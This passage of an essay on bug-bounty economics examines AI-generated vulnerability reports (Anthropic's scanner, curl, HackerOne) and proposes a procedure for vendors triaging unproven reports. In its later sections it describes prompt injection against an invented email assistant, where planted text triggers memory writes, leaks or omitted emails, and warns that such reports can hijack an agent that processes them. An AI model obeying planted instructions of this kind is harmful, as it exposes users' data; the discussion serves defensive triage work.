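The reviewed findings are also not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity flaws, and a model may be more accurate about a dramatic memory error than about a subtle one. The dashboard shows only that between 16% and 99% of all candidates are valid, depending on how many of the 31,590 unreviewed ones are real.

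Anthropic also doesn't say what share of the 3,225 findings sent straight to maintainers were valid. Some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic says these findings may include false positives. In November, it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings duplicated others it had already found.

Three days after that update, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. The curl team judged that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were "just bugs", 3 were not bugs, and 1 was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Following the advice in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

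Therefore, 91% of the findings in the same batch identified a real problem, but 11% identified a vulnerability. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 94.2% and curl's 11%. Severity is another likely reason, since Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low. curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

Only 12% of the findings that Anthropic has reported have a known patch. The rest may still be useful, since patches take time and some maintainers have long queues. A high share of reports can therefore be valid even when few of the bugs have been fixed. Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs that it has not yet reported because its own capacity is limited.

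### Report volumes on HackerOne

HackerOne (2026) reported in April that submissions to its platform had grown 76% in a year. It had confirmed that about 25% described exploitable flaws, a share that held steady as the volume grew. The share of vulnerabilities rated critical or high had risen to 32%, from a historical 26–28%. The additional reports therefore revealed more real and serious flaws, but also created more work.

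Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that growth had reached 130% by the third quarter. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operation, says AI agents now process close to half of all reports by closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and invalid claims. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. It requires people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, but not to an unpaid disclosure programme.

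Growth has been even faster in other programmes. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports a 453% increase for its own programme between October 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Automation does not always make reports less accurate. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* reports that nearly half of more than 1,100 submissions from autonomous "hackbots" were valid.

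Sorting reports faster doesn't necessarily get flaws fixed. In its tenth annual report, HackerOne (2026) found that the number of valid reports still open grew 131% in two years, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. An extra valid report doesn't help users while it remains open. HackerOne sells services for managing the problem, so it has a commercial interest in describing it as urgent.

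### The cost of reading reports

If a share *v* of reports is valid, the recipient reads an average of 1/*v* reports for each valid one. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report to curl took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. If 3.5 people each spend one hour on a report, at the $80 an hour used earlier, the report costs $280. The table uses that cost in every case, so only the valid share varies.

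| Case | Valid share | Reports read per valid finding | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl in 2025, at best | 5% | 20 | $5,600 |
| Anthropic's batch to curl | 11.1% | 9 | $2,520 |
| curl before 2025 | 15% | 6.7 | $1,867 |
| Anthropic's reports to Mozilla | 19.6% | 5.1 | $1,425 |
| HackerOne, April 2026 | 25% | 4 | $1,120 |
| Findings reviewed for Anthropic | 94.2% | 1.06 | $297 |

"Valid" means something different in almost every row, so the table can't be used to rank the senders. For example, 91% of Anthropic's batch to curl would be valid if ordinary bugs counted, and a project that wants to fix its bugs has some reason to count them.

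Reading a report is worthwhile if its chance of being valid, multiplied by the benefit of fixing the flaw, exceeds the cost of reading it. At $280 a report, the share of valid reports needed to break even is 0.28% if a valid finding is worth $100,000, 2.8% if it is worth $10,000, and 14% if it is worth $2,000. A 5% valid share therefore justified reading reports of serious flaws but not minor ones. As of May 2026, curl's most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023, so its maintainers spent most of their reading time on minor flaws.

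But a rare serious finding can justify the cost of reading many unproductive reports. Stenberg says in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that he joined Anthropic's scanning programme because the company had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. If reading a report costs $280, finding one flaw worth $100,000 would cover the cost of reading about 357 reports.

This calculation assumes that somebody has time to read the reports. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described about ten new reports a day. At 3.5 hours each, a week's reports would take 245 hours, or about six full-time jobs. Most of the seven people on curl's security team had other jobs when Stenberg made the estimate, and he guessed that some might have three hours a week for the project. Such a team can't read every report worth reading, so it has to start with those that offer the most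 benefit per hour.

Large companies also lack time to verify findings. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November cites a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees said they had closed or postponed findings without fully verifying them because they lacked time.

A quick first check can save the vendor a lot of time. Suppose 5 of 100 reports are valid, and one person spends five minutes checking each. If that check rejects 75 of the invalid reports and none of the valid ones, the team spends 96 hours instead of the 350 it would take to review every report in full. The saving disappears if invalid reports look as credible as valid ones, as many did at curl in 2025.

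Senders can create this work cheaply. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. A sender who forwards such a list unchecked leaves the recipient to pay for the review.

### Why a bounty can discourage checking

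Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, explained this behaviour with a mathematical model well before AI tools made it common. In their model, a hacker divides time between finding possible flaws and checking them. The organisation pays only for valid reports but must process all of them.

Without any rule against invalid reports, the hacker's best choice is to report possible flaws without checking them. A real flaw earns the same bounty whether or not the hacker checked it, and a false one brings no penalty. The hacker can use the time saved to look for more possible flaws or do something else.

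One remedy is an accuracy threshold, which admits only people whose reports are valid often enough. The signal score that Node.js requires on HackerOne is a rule of this kind. If a share Φ of a hacker's discoveries is real and the programme demands accuracy α, the hacker has to check this share of them:

(α − Φ) / (α × (1 − Φ))

Suppose a hacker finds 100 possible flaws, of which 5 are real, and the programme requires 15% accuracy. By the formula, the hacker must check 70 of the 100. The hacker can expect to discard 66 or 67 false ones, then report the 5 real flaws along with 28 or 29 unchecked false ones. If the programme required 50% accuracy, the hacker would have to check 95.

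Rules like this seem to have worked when people wrote their own reports. Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne figures in which the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to around 25% after the platform introduced accuracy thresholds and limits on how many reports a person could send. They also warn that strict rules lead to fewer valid reports, because some hackers give up and others spend too long checking. They propose rewarding hackers directly for accuracy instead, so that each can decide how much checking is worthwhile.

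An accuracy score deters only people who care about their score. Stenberg complained in 2025 that someone with a ruined reputation on HackerOne could open a new account. HackerOne's identity checks make that harder.

In the later model by Oyama and colleagues, stricter rules leave the vendor with less to read, but attackers do damage when those rules drive experts away. In one set of calculations, stricter rules raise the vendor's total costs from 13.1 to 14.3 units if reading reports is free, but only from 14.95 to 15.01 at a reading burden of 0.2. Reading costs grow in proportion to the burden, so the rules start to save money at a burden of about 0.21.

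These units don't correspond to dollars, so a vendor can't use them to tell where it falls relative to the threshold. But the threshold rises with the damage an attack would cause, so strict rules are most likely to hurt the vendors that would suffer the most damage. At the values Oyama and colleagues tested, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it can already reduce the number of reports by paying less.

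Neither model covers the situation in the invented example, where the vendor can run the test for a tenth of what it would cost the researcher. A rule that makes the researcher run the test wastes money there. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, only the hacker can check a finding before reporting it, so the organisation has to find a way to make the hacker check.

### Whether AI agents meet the same conditions

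Mozilla had an automatic check that took little effort, a sender it had come to trust and an agreement to receive the findings in bulk. The automatic check is the hardest of these to reproduce for an agent. A crash shows at once that a browser has malfunctioned, but each action in an attack on an agent may be something the product normally does, such as saving a note or sending a message. Piao and colleagues point out that AI flaws are harder to classify and fix because they often depend on probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional threat models.

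A program can still check for an effect the vendor defined in advance. For the memory write, it can compare the assistant's memory before and after the assistant summarises an outsider's email. For the leak, it can automate the earlier test with a random word in a test mailbox. Anthropic calls such a tool a "task verifier", a trusted way to confirm that an AI agent has achieved its goal, and says these tools helped it find the Firefox flaws.

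Such checks are less conclusive than a crash. They need many runs, and they detect only the harms someone thought to define. If planted text made the assistant leave an important email out of its summary, neither check would detect the omission.

The vendor's access makes up for some of this. Its engineers may be able to tell from the source code whether anything inspects outgoing mail, which could settle the question before the first trial. They can reset a test account's memory between runs without waiting. They can also search the product's logs for other cases in which an incoming email led to a saved instruction, to learn whether anyone has already attacked real customers. A researcher could not legally obtain that evidence. Privacy rules may limit the search, and a vendor that uses another company's model may have only part of the record.

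Trust in the sender is a weaker guide than Mozilla's experience suggests. In the spring, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model produced five findings labelled "confirmed", and the curl team accepted one. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* describes a list of 22 issues from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who had spent a week examining the code in cooperation with OpenAI. At that point the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

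These senders were capable, and most of what Anthropic later sent was at least a real bug. But the senders and curl disagreed about which bugs were vulnerabilities. Three of the rejected Mythos findings, for example, were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Agent vendors have similar disputes with researchers over intended behaviour, and would probably gain more from publishing the boundaries they promise to defend than from choosing their reporters carefully.

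Reports can also arrive faster than a team can handle them. curl had volunteered for Anthropic's scanner but received all 45 findings in one email, and Stenberg spent several days entering them gradually to spare the team. Another 25 arrived in the week before a release, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, says the team postponed them all. One researcher with one report about an assistant doesn't cause this problem, but a vendor can't agree on a pace with hundreds of strangers.

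More strangers are reporting AI vulnerabilities. HackerOne counted 222% more valid reports of them over two years, and reports of leaked system prompts grew by 557%. No agent vendor appears to have published what share of its reports are valid, so any break-even calculation for agents still depends on a guess at that share.

### A procedure for handling unproven reports

A vendor can first sort reports by what the sender has observed, using the four levels of evidence. The sender's claimed severity should carry little weight at this stage, since, according to Stenberg, it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

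| Level | First step | If the step fails to confirm the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing observed | Run an automatic test if one exists; otherwise ask for one observed step | Close the report |
| 1: one step observed | Repeat that step, then try the next | Keep the pattern on file |
| 2: most of the chain observed | Run the missing step on a private copy | Fix any observed part that crosses a boundary, and file the rest |
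| 3: complete attack | Repeat it often enough for the stated success rate | Ask for session identifiers and check the logs |

The vendor should group reports by the permission or check that failed before testing any of them. For example, fifty reported emails that all cause the assistant to write to its memory need only one investigation.

In the example of the invented assistant, an engineer can run the test that the researcher suggested but didn't run. An AI agent could do much of this work. OpenAI's system reproduced about three-quarters of the Linux flaws it suspected, though testing a hosted assistant is a different task.

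A cheap automatic test can also change which reports are worth examining. Suppose a level 0 report has a 1% chance of describing a flaw worth $10,000. Investigating it for $600 would lose the vendor $500 on average. Now suppose an AI agent can first test each report for $20, and the test flags 80% of reports that describe real flaws and 2% of those that don't. If a person spends $600 investigating only the flagged reports, the vendor gains about $43 per report received. If the test instead flags 10% of the reports without real flaws, the vendor loses about $4 per report, so it should measure the false-alarm rate before relying on such a test.

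A report about prompt injection may contain text that can hijack an agent handling it. The vendor should run the agent in an isolated environment, without access to other reports or customer data, and have a person confirm its results. When HackerOne closes a report automatically, a person reviews it if the researcher comments, which is a sensible safeguard.

The vendor should tell the researcher what it tested, how many times, and which step failed. curl's labels are a good model for what happens next. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that every suspected vulnerability starts under "ASSESS" and then gets a severity or "NONE". The team can reassess a "NONE" if someone objects convincingly. A researcher who clearly labelled an inference as one should not lose reputation because the vendor's test disproved it.

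Unconfirmed patterns are worth keeping on file because a leak that fails in 29 sessions today may succeed after the vendor changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool. The file should record the suspected path, the product version and the number of trials, so that the vendor can repeat the test after each major update. It should also have an expiry date, or the vendor will end up with a second backlog.

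The vendor should be careful about using the file to train its model. Help Net Security's *Week in review* of 22 November (2026) reports that agents retrained on a larger collection of prompt injection attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests. The file needs only one entry per mechanism for testing.

A dated receipt would protect the researcher while the report is pending. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each of its own findings, a string computed from the text that anyone can later use to check whether the text has changed. An agent vendor could do the same with a partial report. If someone else completed the attack six months later, either researcher could prove what the first one knew and when.

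*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* predicts that reward programmes will increasingly pay for the quality of the evidence in a report instead of what the paper calls "generated suspicion". A vendor could pay in stages, with a small amount when it reproduces the step the researcher observed and more if its own test shows the harm. GitHub's and Anthropic's small rewards depend instead on what the vendor changes afterwards.

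For the invented report, the vendor might pay $250 if it reproduces the memory write and another $2,250 if the leak is real. With a 90% chance of reproducing the write and a 30% chance of a leak, the researcher could expect $900 for $240 of work. If the vendor made both payments, the total would be half the $5,000 award assumed earlier for a complete attack, which is reasonable because the vendor does the last part of the work itself. Including the $600 test, the vendor would expect to spend $1,500 and prevent $30,000 of harm.

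Most of the money should stay in the second stage. In July 2024, Google raised its rewards by up to 200% for the flaws with the highest impact, and it then received more high-value reports (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). A large first-stage payment could have the opposite effect and attract people who collect harmless memory writes.

Even a $250 payment gives a spammer some reason to send hundreds of guesses, since by Laszka and colleagues' reasoning the sender still loses nothing when a report is false. The vendor could limit each newcomer to, say, three unconfirmed reports at a time and raise the limit as it confirms that person's reports. This would barely affect a researcher with one partial finding, but someone with 3,560 untested findings would have to choose which three to send.
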